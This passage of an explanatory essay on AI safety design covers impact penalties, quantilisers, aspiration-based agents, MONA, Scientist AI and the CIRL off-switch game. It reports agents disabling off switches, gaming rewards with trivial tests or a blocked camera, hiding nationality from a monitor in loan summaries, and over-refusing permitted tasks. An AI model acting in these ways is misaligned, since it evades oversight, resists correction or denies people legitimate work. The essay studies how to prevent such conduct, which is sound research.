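Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaced states with goals. Their method, attainable utility preservation, gives the agent a set of auxiliary reward functions, which can be random, and penalises any change in how well the agent could do on them:

penalty(s, a) = sum over i of |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

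scale(s) = sum over i of Qᵢ(s, ∅)

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × penalty(s, a) / scale(s)

Qᵢ(s, a) is the most reward the agent could get on auxiliary goal i after taking action a in state s, and ∅ is the action of doing nothing.

Suppose the robot has three auxiliary goals, on which it could earn rewards of 4, 6 and 10 after doing nothing. The scale is their sum, 20. The robot is trying to get a jar from a stuck cupboard. Wrenching the door off would change the rewards to 1, 6 and 9, so the penalty is 3 + 0 + 1 = 4. With λ at 0.67, the paper's default, this lowers the robot's reward by 0.67 × 4/20, or about 0.13. If the jar is worth 0.1, the robot doesn't wrench the door off. Easing the door open might change the three figures by only 0.2 in total, a reduction of less than 0.01, so the robot does that instead.

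The hope is that actions which ruin many random goals usually also ruin what people really want. In small grid worlds, five random goals were enough to keep the agent from causing side effects.

The penalty also applies to gains in ability, because an agent gains ability when it evades correction. If doing nothing would lead to shutdown, disabling the off switch improves how well the agent can do on nearly every goal. The formula penalises that improvement without needing a rule about off switches, and it would penalise hiding from the owner for the same reason. This makes the penalty a more promising response to instrumental goals than banning them one by one.

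The simplest version nevertheless failed the off-switch test, because it compared disabling the switch now with doing nothing for one step, after which the agent could still disable the switch. With an auxiliary reward of 1 for each step the agent stays on and a discount factor γ of 0.996, the penalty was 1. If the agent had compared disabling the switch with being shut down, the penalty would have been 1/(1 − γ), or 250. Turner and colleagues suggest using a world model to follow both choices several steps into the future, which would make the penalty depend on how well the agent predicts.

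### Results in SafeLife

SafeLife is a video game based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die according to how many living neighbours they have. An agent can disrupt a pattern just by walking near it, and the damage can spread. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), which introduced the game, said that side-effect measures needed more research before they could handle large, changing environments.

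Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, tried attainable utility preservation there with a single auxiliary goal, which a neural network derived from random exploration. The task reward ignored the green cells, and the researchers measured side effects by how much the agent disturbed them. They compared the agent with one trained by the same algorithm without the penalty:

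| Task | Side effects, as a share of the unpenalised agent's | Task reward |
|---|---|---|
| Create cells in marked places | 28% | Higher |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same |
| Create cells with more green cells nearby | 63% | Lower |
| Create cells while others appear at random | 39% | 11% higher |

The penalty therefore reduced side effects in all four tasks and lowered the agent's reward in only one. Turner and colleagues suspect that it also happened to guide the agent's learning. A cruder penalty, for any cell that differed from its starting state, prevented more damage than theirs in two of the three tasks without random changes, but the agent earned less reward. In the task with random changes, the agent with the cruder penalty wandered about and usually earned nothing.

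These results come from agents playing the same levels they had trained on, and side effects tended to increase when the researchers trained them on more levels. An auxiliary goal built from a random projection of the screen did much worse in most tasks, so not every arbitrary goal works. At high penalty weights, the agent stopped moving.

### Choosing what to compare with

A side-effect penalty measures change against a baseline, and each obvious choice of baseline gives the agent a bad incentive in some situations. One choice is the state of the world when the agent started. Krakovna and colleagues tested this in a simulated sushi restaurant, where a dish travels along a conveyor belt towards a hungry customer. Eating the sushi is irreversible, so the agent took the dish off the belt to keep the world as it was. A kitchen robot with this baseline might likewise stop the family from eating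 the rice.

A designer can instead compare the world with what would have happened if the agent had never acted. The customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the agent leaves it alone. But this baseline can lead an agent to undo its own good work. In another test, the agent earned a reward for rescuing a vase that was about to fall off the end of a belt. Without the agent the vase would have broken, so every further step with an intact vase counted as a deviation, and the agent put the vase back on the belt after collecting its reward.

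Comparing each action with doing nothing for just that step removes this incentive, because the agent is penalized for the rescue only once. It also removes the incentive to clean up. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) describes a robot that opens the front door to go shopping. If the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase. The robot is penalized for the vase when it opens the door, because the penalty is calculated as if the robot will do nothing afterwards. Closing the door does not reduce that penalty.

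Another proposal keeps the baseline in which the agent never acted and rewards the agent for every step on which its task remains done, so that undoing the task loses reward. Lindner and colleagues object that many tasks have no clear end, and that a reward large enough to protect the result might also outweigh the penalty for harm. The continuing reward would also give the agent a reason to prevent its own shutdown. They would rather have the agent work out which changes are consequences of the finished task, such as the intact vase, and leave those in place while it undoes the rest. That requires a causal model of the world, and they had no general version for tasks without a goal state.

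Doing nothing is not always a safe baseline. If a car's controller does nothing on a motorway, the car will probably crash, so a penalty that measures side effects against inaction can fail to count a crash as one.

### Effects that are too small to matter or large enough to want

Small actions can have large and unpredictable consequences. A robot that walks across a room disturbs the air, which eventually changes the weather. If its penalty counts such changes, the robot may not move at all. Lowering the penalty's weight until the robot moves can also let it do real damage, because the penalty can't distinguish rain falling on a different afternoon from a hurricane. Better prediction makes this worse, since a more capable agent foresees more of its effects. Lindner and colleagues suggest comparing the probabilities of outcomes with and without the agent's actions, so that differences due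 to chance would largely cancel out. They didn't know of anyone who had built such a measure.

The size of an effect is also a poor guide to its value. In another of their examples, an AI system runs a chemical plant and is penalised for each kilogram of waste. It may choose a reaction that produces a little toxic waste over one that produces a lot of oxygen as waste. Adjusting the weight of the penalty doesn't fix this, because a high weight makes the system shut the plant and a lower one still favours the toxic reaction. A cure for Parkinson's disease would change millions of lives, so a penalty based on the size of the change would discourage the cure as it would a disaster.

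Designers could put values into the measure, for example by choosing auxiliary goals that toxic waste would hinder but oxygen would not. But then they need a list of what matters, which the method was meant to make unnecessary. Attainable utility preservation also measures only the agent's ability to achieve goals, not people's. If the kitchen robot threw away a box of old letters, its ability to pursue a few random goals might hardly change, even though the family could never replace the letters.

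The penalty's weight is hard to set even with a good measure of side effects. Suppose the family wants the robot to carry the soup, which is worth 10 points at a 1 per cent risk, but not to stand on a worn chair to dust a lamp, which is worth 9 at a 1.2 per cent risk. The weight has to be below 1,000 to allow the first and above 750 to prevent the second. A cautious designer who starts at 2,000 and lowers it in steps of 700 will try 1,300, which stops both, and then 600, which allows both. Lindner and colleagues warn that this can happen with any fixed step. Quantilisers, which limit how hard an agent optimises, do not need a measure of side effects.

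### What restrictions cost language-model agents

For agents built on language models, the cheapest restriction is a warning in the prompt. Sha, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Agent Safety Alignment via Reinforcement Learning*, compared a guarding prompt with training in a simulated environment. The training rewarded an agent for carrying out harmless requests, refusing malicious ones and asking for confirmation before sensitive actions, such as deleting files. One version learned to handle harmful requests from users, and another also learned to handle tools that return malicious instructions. These are the scores for a model with 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in its network):

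| Version | Tool use (BFCL) | Tool use (BFCL-Live) | Ordinary tasks, own test | Malicious requests resisted, own test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 95.5 | 74.8 | 75.0 | 5.6 |
| Guarding prompt | 59.3 | 32.9 | 4.3 | 64.9 |
| Trained on user threats | 68.5 | 32.2 | 92.5 | 97.3 |
| Trained on user and tool threats | 67.3 | 42.2 | 94.6 | 99.2 |

The Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard (BFCL) tests whether a model calls tools correctly. The guarding prompt lowered the agent's BFCL score by 36 points and made it nearly useless on the researchers' own ordinary tasks. Training protected the agent better and harmed performance less, but still lowered its BFCL score by 27 or 28 points.

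Sha and colleagues conclude that safety training preserves usefulness, citing their smaller model, with 7 billion parameters, whose BFCL score fell only from 95.3 to 91.3 after training on both kinds of threat. The guarding prompt lowered that model's score to 91.0, so the 36-point fall is not a general effect of adding a warning. On BFCL-Live, however, both trained versions of the smaller model scored 54.7, down from 75.2 before training. The gains on the researchers' own test may be partly due to its similarity to the training environment, since both drew on the same earlier project.

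Safety scores can also reward an agent for doing nothing. On the public benchmark ASB, Sha and colleagues counted an agent as safe if it didn't call a tool or if it asked for confirmation first, so an agent that refused every request would have scored 100. The 14-billion-parameter model scored 91.5 with the guarding prompt, higher than either trained version.

*AgentBoundary* (Yang, Mi and colleagues, 2026) presents a test designed to catch this. It starts from the constrained problem of maximising success on permitted tasks while limiting the rate of forbidden actions. It then uses matched versions of each task to separate how risky the task looks from whether the agent has permission. For the kitchen robot, clearing out expired medicines at the family's request would look risky but be permitted, while tidying the hall table might look routine but involve opening a neighbour's parcel without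 permission.

GPT-5.5 blocked 99.5 per cent of the unauthorised actions that looked routine, but completed only 28.7 per cent of the permitted tasks that looked risky. The corresponding figures were 99.9 and 40.4 per cent for Claude Opus 4.8, and 97.4 and 37.1 per cent for Qwen3.8-27B. An "uncensored" version of Qwen3.8-27B completed 90.2 per cent of the permitted tasks, but blocked only 66.4 per cent of the unauthorised actions. Within this one model family, then, the same caution that blocks unauthorised actions also seems to stop the model from completing permitted tasks.

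Other results show that the trade-off between safety and task completion isn't fixed. Kimi K3 matched GPT-5.5's 99.5 per cent for safety and completed 58.7 per cent of the permitted tasks, about twice as many as GPT-5.5. When Yang and colleagues ran GPT-5.5 in OpenClaw, software that encourages an agent to keep using its tools until the task is done, its completion rate rose to 36.6 per cent with no loss of safety. They also trained a small module that revises the agent's reasoning before each action, based on what the agent has learned so far about its permissions. Across ten systems, the module raised completion of permitted tasks by an average of 18.2 percentage points and blocking of unauthorised actions by 5.4, although safety fell in two systems. The tasks were designed to be confusing, so completion rates would be higher in everyday use.

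An agent can learn this distinction if its training examples include safe ways to finish a task as well as refusals. Kang, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, trained a model to operate a computer and added hazards, such as fake websites and deceptive pop-ups, to tasks it could still complete safely. They score such a task by multiplying a completion score by a safety score, which is zero if the agent ever triggers the hazard. An agent that gives up therefore scores no better than one that triggers the hazard while finishing the task.

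After training on ordinary tasks, hazardous tasks and refusals together, the model completed 49.7 per cent of the tasks in OSWorld, a test of computer use, and avoided 66.3 per cent of attacks in a separate safety test. Further reinforcement learning on ordinary tasks raised completion to 54.2 per cent but lowered avoidance to 64.3 per cent. Kang and colleagues found that the refusal examples produced most of the improvement in avoiding attacks, while the examples of finishing tasks safely preserved more of the model's usefulness at a similar level of safety.

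## Limits on how hard an agent pursues its objective

Penalties, budgets and filters all need a measure of harm or change. A designer without a good measure can leave the objective unchanged and limit how hard the robot pursues it.

LeCun has suggested that ordinary engineering already provides a limit. He has pointed out that engineers make machines minimise cost functions, and that a cost that cannot fall below zero cannot diverge to infinity as it is minimised. This is mathematically correct, but many reinforcement-learning agents maximise rewards that have no upper limit.

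Suppose the kitchen robot receives a penalty of 1 for each day the pantry is empty, and ordinary shopping keeps the pantry full with probability 0.99. The expected penalty is 0.01 a day. If the robot also guards the door and turns visitors away, the probability rises to 0.999 and the expected penalty falls to 0.001, so the robot guards the door. A lock might raise the probability to 0.9999. The expected penalty can't fall below zero, but no plan brings it to exactly zero, so the robot always has something left to gain, like Bostrom's agent that keeps recounting its 32 paperclips.

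The floor limits what the robot can save by guarding to 0.01 a day, so a penalty of 0.02 for each day of guarding would stop it, however clever the robot is. No fixed penalty could guarantee that if the reward had no upper limit. But a single act with lasting effects, such as fitting the lock, can save 0.01 a day for years. With a discount factor γ of 0.999, the total saving can reach 10, so a one-off penalty of 1 would not prevent it. The designer also has to think of guarding and locks before she can penalise them. The floor protects only what the cost measures, so anything an incomplete objective omits can still get worse without limit.

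She could instead tell the robot that 0.99 is good enough. Taylor and colleagues call this kind of design mild optimisation, in which a system pursues its goals "without trying too hard". The simplest version, satisficing, accepts any plan that passes a threshold. But a plan that locks the family out also passes, and satisficing gives the robot no reason to prefer the shopping trip.

### Quantilisers

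Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a kind of agent she called a quantiliser. The designer starts from a trusted distribution of actions, for example everything a human housekeeper might do, weighted by how likely a housekeeper is to do it. The agent ranks these actions by its own objective, keeps the best fraction q and picks one of them at random.

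A pantry-stocking robot might have records of 100,000 weeks in which housekeepers kept pantries stocked. In one of those weeks, the housekeeper stole the neighbour's delivery, and the robot's cost function ranks that week best. A maximiser would copy the theft every time. A quantiliser with q = 0.01 copies a random week from the best 1,000, so it steals one time in 1,000 on average.

The general bound takes two steps. Write D(a) for the probability of action a in the trusted distribution and Q(a) for the probability that the quantiliser takes it. Keeping only the top fraction q multiplies the probability of each action in it by 1/q and sets the rest to zero (an action that straddles the cut-off gets something in between):

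Q(a) ≤ D(a) / q

If h(a) is the harm from action a, and harm is never negative, then:

expected harm = sum over a of Q(a)h(a) ≤ (1/q) × sum over a of D(a)h(a)

With q = 0.01, the robot does at most 100 times as much expected harm as the housekeepers, so a harm they have a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance with the robot. This limit holds however badly the designer wrote the objective. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), no strategy with an equally good guarantee does better on the objective. The announcement also says that a satisficer might build a maximiser to do its work, whereas a quantiliser is unlikely to if this is very rare in the trusted distribution.

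### What the trusted distribution has to be like

The bound is useful only if harm is very rare in the trusted distribution. If housekeepers hoarded food in one week out of 20, the best 1 per cent of weeks could all involve hoarding. Confirming that a harm is rare enough also takes a lot of data. After 300 weeks without a theft, we can conclude only that the rate is probably below 1 in 100, which with q = 0.01 could still allow a theft nearly every week.

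*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilising to picking from a large heap of apples with one rotten apple in it, and raises the question of where a trusted distribution would come from. Human behaviour is the obvious source, but humans have never had some of the options an artificial agent might have, such as copying itself onto another computer. A distribution that treated all outcomes alike would not help either, since it would still favour survival in games like Pac-Man. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), covers quantilisers in its results on retargetable decision-making.

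Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, divides what people want into the written reward and an unwritten remainder, and finds that the guarantee also requires an upper limit on the remainder. Suppose half of the housekeepers' weeks bring an unwritten benefit of 100 and the other half bring an unwritten harm of 100, so that copying weeks at random averages zero. If the harmful weeks score better on the written reward, a quantiliser with q = 0.5 copies only those and averages −100. If the unwritten benefits have no limit, the loss has no limit either, and plain imitation gives the best guarantee.

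The bound also weakens over many steps. Suppose a harmful plan takes three actions, each of which a person would take one time in 100, independently of the others. A person would then complete the plan one time in a million. If the robot quantilises each action separately with q = 0.01, and each of the three ranks in the top 1 per cent, it completes the plan every time. Quantilising has then multiplied the probability of harm by 1/q³ instead of at most 1/q. The robot could quantilise whole plans instead, but with just ten options at each of 20 steps, there are 10²⁰ plans. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* gives an efficient algorithm, provided that the hidden harm is a penalty added to the reward at each step.

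A smaller q makes the agent more inventive but weakens the guarantee. If a housekeeper would think of an excellent new supplier only one time in a million, q has to be about one in a million for the robot to find that supplier reliably. The guarantee would then allow the robot to cause a harm every time, even if the housekeeper would cause it only one time in 100,000.

Carey tested quantilisers on three games in which he gave the agents a misleading reward. In one, a car had to climb out of a valley to a finishing line but was rewarded for being far to the right, and an agent trained on that reward stayed on the right-hand hill. In another, a one-legged robot had to hop forward but was rewarded for leaning forward, so it leaned and fell over. The third was video pinball, where an agent could score by trapping the ball between two bumpers. The quantilisers learned from 380 to 3,835 recorded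 human attempts at each game and did better at the real task than the reward-maximising agents in all three.

Imitating the recordings was harder to beat. A quantiliser with q = 0.01 clearly beat imitation in the hopping task, but quantilisers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two tasks, including pinball, the only task where the theory guaranteed anything. This doesn't refute the theorem, because the trained quantilisers only approximated the ideal one, but it suggests that the guarantee is little help in predicting which method will work best in practice.

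### Set points and aspirations

An animal doesn't try to make its body temperature as high as possible. It keeps it near a set point, and engineers can write objectives of the same homeostatic kind. A pantry with a set point of 10 kilograms of rice might have this cost:

cost = (x − 10)²

Here x is the amount of rice in kilograms. The penalty is 9 for having either 7 or 13 kilograms and 8,100 for having 100, so this robot has no reason to overstock.

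An agent that keeps a pantry at a set point still has a reason to guard the door. Squaring the penalty for deviations strengthens that reason, because an empty pantry then carries a penalty of 100. If the pantry is at its set point with probability 0.99 and otherwise empty, the expected penalty is 1, and guarding lowers it to 0.1. The designer would need to add another term that penalizes the disruption guarding causes, such as limiting the family's access to their own food.

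Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas, in *Soft maximin approaches to Multi-Objective Decision-making for encoding human intuitive values*, looked for ways to combine several such terms. One of their formulas adds up task rewards and subtracts the square of each deviation from a safety target. A robot using it would accept a deviation of 1 to gain 3 points. It would reject a deviation of 3 to gain 5 points, but accept it to gain 100.

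Another of their formulas treats losses much more severely. It transforms the value x of each objective before adding them up:

f(x) = ln(x + 1) if x is above 0, and 1 − e⁻ˣ otherwise

A gain of 3 counts for 1.39 and a loss of 3 counts for −19.1. To make up for that loss, the robot would need a gain of nearly 200 million on another objective. Smith and colleagues let the formula allow some losses because an agent with dozens of objectives that judged each action only by its worst effect would usually find that doing nothing was best.

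Smith and colleagues tested their formulas in four small grid worlds. In one, an agent could reach its goal in six moves by leaving two doors open, in eight by closing them behind it, or in ten by going round. The researchers wanted it to take the eight-move route. They found that agents using the loss-averse formula learned faster than agents using the best earlier method, which puts safety first up to a fixed threshold. The tests were about side effects in worlds of a few squares, so they are weak evidence about whether a capable planner would leave the pantry door unguarded.

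The mathematician Jobst Heitzig and his collaborators want to design agents that do not maximise. In their approach, described in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024), people give the agent an aspiration, such as keeping the pantry full with a probability between 0.98 and 0.995. Guarding the door would raise the probability above this range, so the robot has no reason to do it. This approach deals more directly than any other proposal for limiting optimisation with the problem that a bounded cost leaves unsolved.

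The agent uses its world model to work out which results remain possible after each action, picks among actions that keep the aspiration within reach, and adjusts the aspiration as it goes. If the family wants an expected 10 kilograms of rice this week, the robot could buy 6 today and carry forward an aspiration of 4. It could also choose at random between a 6-kilogram trip and an 18-kilogram delivery, with a one-third chance of the delivery. Since many plans meet the aspiration, the robot can choose among them using separate safety criteria, such as how much each plan would change the robot's surroundings.

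A one-in-ten chance of 100 kilograms also has an expected value of 10 kilograms, so the designer has to limit the spread of results as well as the average. If somebody kept emptying the pantry, the agent might have to lock it to reach even a probability of 0.98. The group also assumes a planner whose decision rule engineers write by hand, which excludes agents that consist of one large trained network, as most language-model agents do.

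### Short horizons with approval

Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), rejects methods that weaken an agent's optimisation in general, because they would limit everything it plans and does. It is more favourable to shortening the agent's planning horizon. In *MONA* (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval), another Google DeepMind paper, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) tested a method of this type.

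Where ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the return, MONA trains the agent to choose an action a in state s that maximises only:

r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a)

The first term is the immediate reward. The second is approval: an overseer estimates how much the action improves the agent's prospects, without seeing what follows. A family would approve when the robot checks the shop's opening hours, because they can see how that leads to rice. They would see no use in turning the pantry camera to the wall, so the robot would get no reward for it, even if a blocked camera let it collect undeserved reward the next day.

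In the first experiment, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. It earned reward for valid, correct tests, whether or not they covered the whole problem. Suppose easy and thorough tests both earn 0.9, but the code earns 1.0 with easy tests and 0.6 with thorough ones. Ordinary training adds the two rewards, so easy tests lead to a total of 1.9 instead of 1.5, and the model is pushed towards writing them. MONA trains the test-writing step only on the 0.9 for the tests, so it doesn't favour easy ones. In practice, the model trained in the ordinary way learned to write trivial tests and poor code. The MONA model earned less reward, but its code did better on separate, high-quality tests.

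The second experiment used invented loan applications. A model first summarised an application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then made the loan decision from the summary alone. The researchers arranged the data so that nationality predicted the rewarded decision every time and cash flow only 70 per cent of the time. Under ordinary training, the model learned to encode nationality in the summary's tone, describing the same finances more favourably for a Welsh teacher than for an English one. A monitor that penalised any mention of nationality detected almost none of this. The MONA model scored about as well as possible without using nationality, and changing the nationality on an application did not change its decisions.

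In the third experiment, an agent in a grid world had to push one box into a hole. It could push in two and collect the reward twice if it blocked a camera with a box. An agent with a long horizon learned to block the camera, but a MONA agent didn't. This setup also let the researchers add noise to the approval. With more noise, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well, but even with a lot of noise, some horizons gave good performance without cheating.

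Language models judged the steps in the first two experiments, and a calculation based on the desired behaviour provided the approval in the third, so none of the experiments used human approval. Approval also has to be based on prediction rather than results. When the researchers based it on how a frozen copy of the model would go on to decide the loan, the hidden signals came back.

MONA leaves some ways of cheating open. A model can still write code that lists the expected test answers, because that takes only one step. It can also earn reward by persuading the overseer that a bad action is good. Designers therefore have to keep each step small enough for the overseer to judge. MONA also changes only what training rewards. It would stop reinforcing the kind of multi-step plan followed by the agents that broke into Hugging Face to learn about a scorer, but a model could still make such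 a plan because of habits from other training.

Training with MONA gives up good strategies that the overseer can't foresee. AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, played a move that experts at first took for a blunder. Farquhar and colleagues think an agent trained with MONA would be very unlikely to learn such a move. They advised against using the method on the systems of early 2025, because developers could probably still detect and correct cheating by those systems. They recommended keeping it for systems whose plans people can no longer evaluate, or for cases where even rare hidden failures are unacceptable.

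### A predictor without goals

Yoshua Bengio would remove the pursuit of outcomes altogether. His nonprofit, LawZero, is working on Scientist AI, a system that estimates how likely a statement is to be true, given other statements. It would have no memory from one question to the next. In *Introducing LawZero*, Bengio compares it to a psychologist who can study a sociopath without behaving like one. In a later talk, he compared it to the laws of physics, which have no preference about how anything turns out.

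Language models learn from what people write, which includes mistakes and lies. *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* (Bengio, 2025) proposes marking verified facts in the training data differently from claims that somebody made. "The pantry is full" and "the robot reported that the pantry is full" would then be different kinds of statement, so people could ask whether the pantry is full without getting an imitation of the robot's report. Such a predictor could serve as a guardrail by estimating the chance that an action proposed by another, untrusted agent will cause harm. A separate rule would block the action if that chance were too high.

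In January 2026, Bengio told Fortune that he was now very confident that people can build AI systems without hidden goals. LeCun answered him the following month, after Bengio presented the idea at the AI Impact Summit in Delhi. The blog post *AI Development As Acceleration Stresses Institutional Wisdom* (2026) reproduces his reply: "I don't think any system can do anything useful without an objective." LeCun agreed that language models are unsafe, but he said this was because they have no objectives and merely imitate the people who wrote their training text. As in his reply to Hinton, he proposed hard-wired objectives with guardrails.

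Part of this disagreement is about words. Scientist AI would have an objective in training, to predict accurately, but no preference about what happens in the world. LeCun's own design includes a predictor of this kind, the world model. *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026) describes predictive networks that are useful by themselves, for example to estimate lift and drag. A predictor doesn't buy groceries by itself, but if an engineer connects it to a program that searches for the action most likely to fill the pantry, the combined system is a planner and has the same reasons as any other planner to guard the door.

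The evidence on LeCun's diagnosis is mixed. The diagnosis fits the seven models that protected another model from shutdown, since they may have picked up that tendency from human writing, but not the Hugging Face break-in, where agents were pursuing a passing score. LeCun himself said those agents were doing what they had been asked to do, which is hard to reconcile with their having no objectives. The loan experiment also counts against him, because the same model with the same rewards learned to hide information when training optimised the final result, but not when it optimised one step ahead. The pursuit of a distant result explains that difference, as Bengio would expect. However, the MONA agents, which were trained one step ahead, had objectives too, so the experiment gives no reason to think that designers must abandon objectives.

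Bengio bases his confidence on an argument about training that has not yet been put to a comparable test. The podcast host Rob Wiblin, who interviewed him in April, reports two objections from critics (Wiblin, 2026). They say that the method would be less sound in practice than in theory, and that it may arrive too late because the leading systems improve quickly and are expensive to match. Using Scientist AI only as a guardrail would ease the second problem, since other companies could keep building the agents. But Scientist AI would still have to understand those agents' plans well enough to predict the harm they would cause.

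## Objectives learned from people

A quantiliser limits the damage from a badly written objective, and Scientist AI would have no preferences about the world. The family could also specify only part of the kitchen robot's objective and have the robot infer their preferences from what they do, say and write. A mistake in the cost function would then matter less, because the robot would treat the function as one piece of evidence among many about their preferences.

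### An agent unsure of its own goal

In inverse reinforcement learning, an older method, a robot observes a person, assumes that the person is acting well and works out which reward function would explain the behaviour. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes two problems with this method. A robot that adopted the reward function of someone who makes coffee every morning would want coffee for itself. And someone who makes coffee efficiently is a poor teacher, because she never shows the robot where the spare coffee is or what to do if the pot stays on the hot plate.

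Their alternative, known as CIRL, is a game with two players and one reward function. The human knows the function's parameters, θ, and the robot starts with only a probability for each possible θ. Both try to maximise:

E[R(s[0], h[0], r[0]; θ) + γR(s[1], h[1], r[1]; θ) + …]

Here s is the state, h is the human's action and r is the robot's action. The robot always tries to maximise the human's reward, but it has to learn what that reward is. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) restates the idea as three principles: the robot's only objective is to satisfy human preferences, it is initially uncertain what they are, and human behaviour is its ultimate source of information about them.

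Sharing a reward gives the human a reason to teach the robot. In one example from the CIRL paper, a woman values a paperclip at θ and a staple at 1 − θ. She makes two items while the robot watches, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. If θ is 0.49, her best immediate choice is to make two staples, worth 1.02. A robot that expects her to choose this way infers that she prefers staples and makes 90, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each instead, she gives up 0.02, but the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. In the best joint strategy, she makes one of each whenever θ is between about 0.45 and 0.55.

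Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also simulated a robot learning to navigate a grid from demonstrations, using 500 random sets of reward parameters. The robot did better after demonstrations chosen to teach than after demonstrations that collected the most reward. However, the demonstrators were programs. The theory of optimal play also assumes that both players can agree on a strategy in advance, which real users and robots can't do.

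### The off-switch game

The same group used this approach to study shutdown. In *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), a robot considers an action whose value to the human is U. The human knows U. The robot moves first. It can act at once, bypassing the human; propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off; or switch itself off, which has a value of 0.

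Suppose the kitchen robot is deciding whether to order 50 kilograms of rice before a snowstorm. The order is worth 10 to the family if they want a reserve and −10 if they don't, and the robot estimates a probability p that they do. Ordering at once has an expected value of 10p − 10(1 − p). If the robot waits for the family to decide and they decide correctly, the order goes ahead only when they want it, so waiting has an expected value of 10p. The table also shows what happens if the family makes the wrong decision one time in ten.

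| p | Act at once | Wait, family never errs | Gain from waiting | Wait, family errs 1 in 10 | Gain from waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| 0.9 | 8 | 9 | 1 | 8 | 0 |
| 0.99 | 9.8 | 9.9 | 0.1 | 8.9 | −0.9 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 9 | −1 |

At p = 0.6, the robot gains by leaving its off switch alone, because the family would press it only to prevent a mistake. In general, if the human decides correctly, the gain from waiting is:

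Δ = min{E[U | U > 0] × P(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0] × P(U < 0)}

The first term is the good the robot would miss by switching itself off, and the second is the harm it would risk by acting at once. Neither can be negative, so waiting is never worse. But as the robot becomes certain, one of the terms falls to zero. At p = 0.99, a delay that reduced the payoff by 0.2, perhaps because the shop was about to close, would make the robot bypass the family.

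If the family errs with probability e, waiting is worth 10(p − e). For any p above 0.5, the robot waits only if 1 − p is greater than e, meaning it is more likely to be wrong about the order than they are. People would sometimes want a machine to behave this way. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer its passenger a big red off switch. In their own model, people make fewer errors when more is at stake, but the robot's decision depends on a similar balance between its uncertainty and human error. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, also model people who reason imperfectly, and find that a robot will leave the switch enabled only if it is uncertain about their utility.

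Designers can't solve this by making the robot as uncertain as possible, because a robot that ignored what it had learned about the family would propose orders they didn't want or fail to propose ones they did. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty strengthened its incentive to wait but made it less useful, especially when it had many actions to choose from. Strict obedience can also make an agent less useful. *The Veto Variable* (2026) cites a result by Milli and colleagues that, when people aren't perfectly rational, an agent that acts on their underlying preferences can serve them better than one that follows their literal instructions.

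### What can remove the incentive to wait

In the game, the human's decision is the robot's only source of information. If the kitchen robot could learn as much from the family's messages, it might disable the switch, read the messages and then decide for itself. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this possibility.

The robot may also know something the family doesn't, such as a storm warning they missed. The family could then reasonably cancel the order, even though the robot would be right, given what it knows, to prevent them. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) proves that such differences in information can give an agent a reason to disable its off switch even when the human is perfectly rational. Giving the human more information can make the agent less willing to wait for the human's decision. *Human Control* (2023) proves that a CIRL agent will respect shutdown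 requests under four conditions. Two of these are that the agent knows what the human has observed and that the human never requests an unnecessary shutdown, and few households would meet either.

A programming error can do more damage. The numbers in an example from *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) could describe a robot choosing between two dinners for a family. A dish with nuts is worth 2 to the family if nobody is allergic and −50 if somebody is. A plain dish is worth 1. There is a 50 per cent chance of an allergy, and the robot can learn from the family's orders. But one robot in ten has a plus sign in its reward function where there should be a minus, so it values the nut dish at 2 without an allergy and 54 with one. It cooks the nut dish whatever the family says, and learning about the allergy only makes it value the dish more. In 5 per cent of cases, the robot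 has this error and somebody is allergic, so the family loses 50. This lowers the family's average result by 2.5, and all the other cases together can add at most 1.9, so the average is below zero.

An ordinary off switch doesn't help, because the faulty robot calculates that it will do better by ignoring it. A switch the robot can't ignore helps, because the family can order the plain dish and shut down any robot that disobeys, for an average of 0.9. But the faulty robot will get around the switch if it can find a way. A large reward for shutting down makes even the working robots shut down.

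CIRL therefore protects people from the mistakes a robot knows it might be making. Carey would rather have shutdown depend on one small module that engineers can verify than on all of the robot's beliefs being correct. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) instead builds deference into the agent's utilities. Its formal model directly checks whether waiting and then receiving an off command would really leave the agent off. The guarantee covers a version of the off-switch game in which the two players have different information, but a trained agent would still have to learn those utilities correctly.

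### Treating a written reward as evidence

A designer who has already written a reward function can still benefit from this kind of uncertainty. In *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017), the robot treats the function as evidence of what she wanted in the situations she had in mind. The method assumes that she is more likely to write a reward function if it leads to good behaviour in training:

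P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × V)

V is the true value of the behaviour that the written reward produces in training, and β measures how good the designer is at designing rewards. The robot uses this and Bayes' rule to calculate how likely each possible true reward is.

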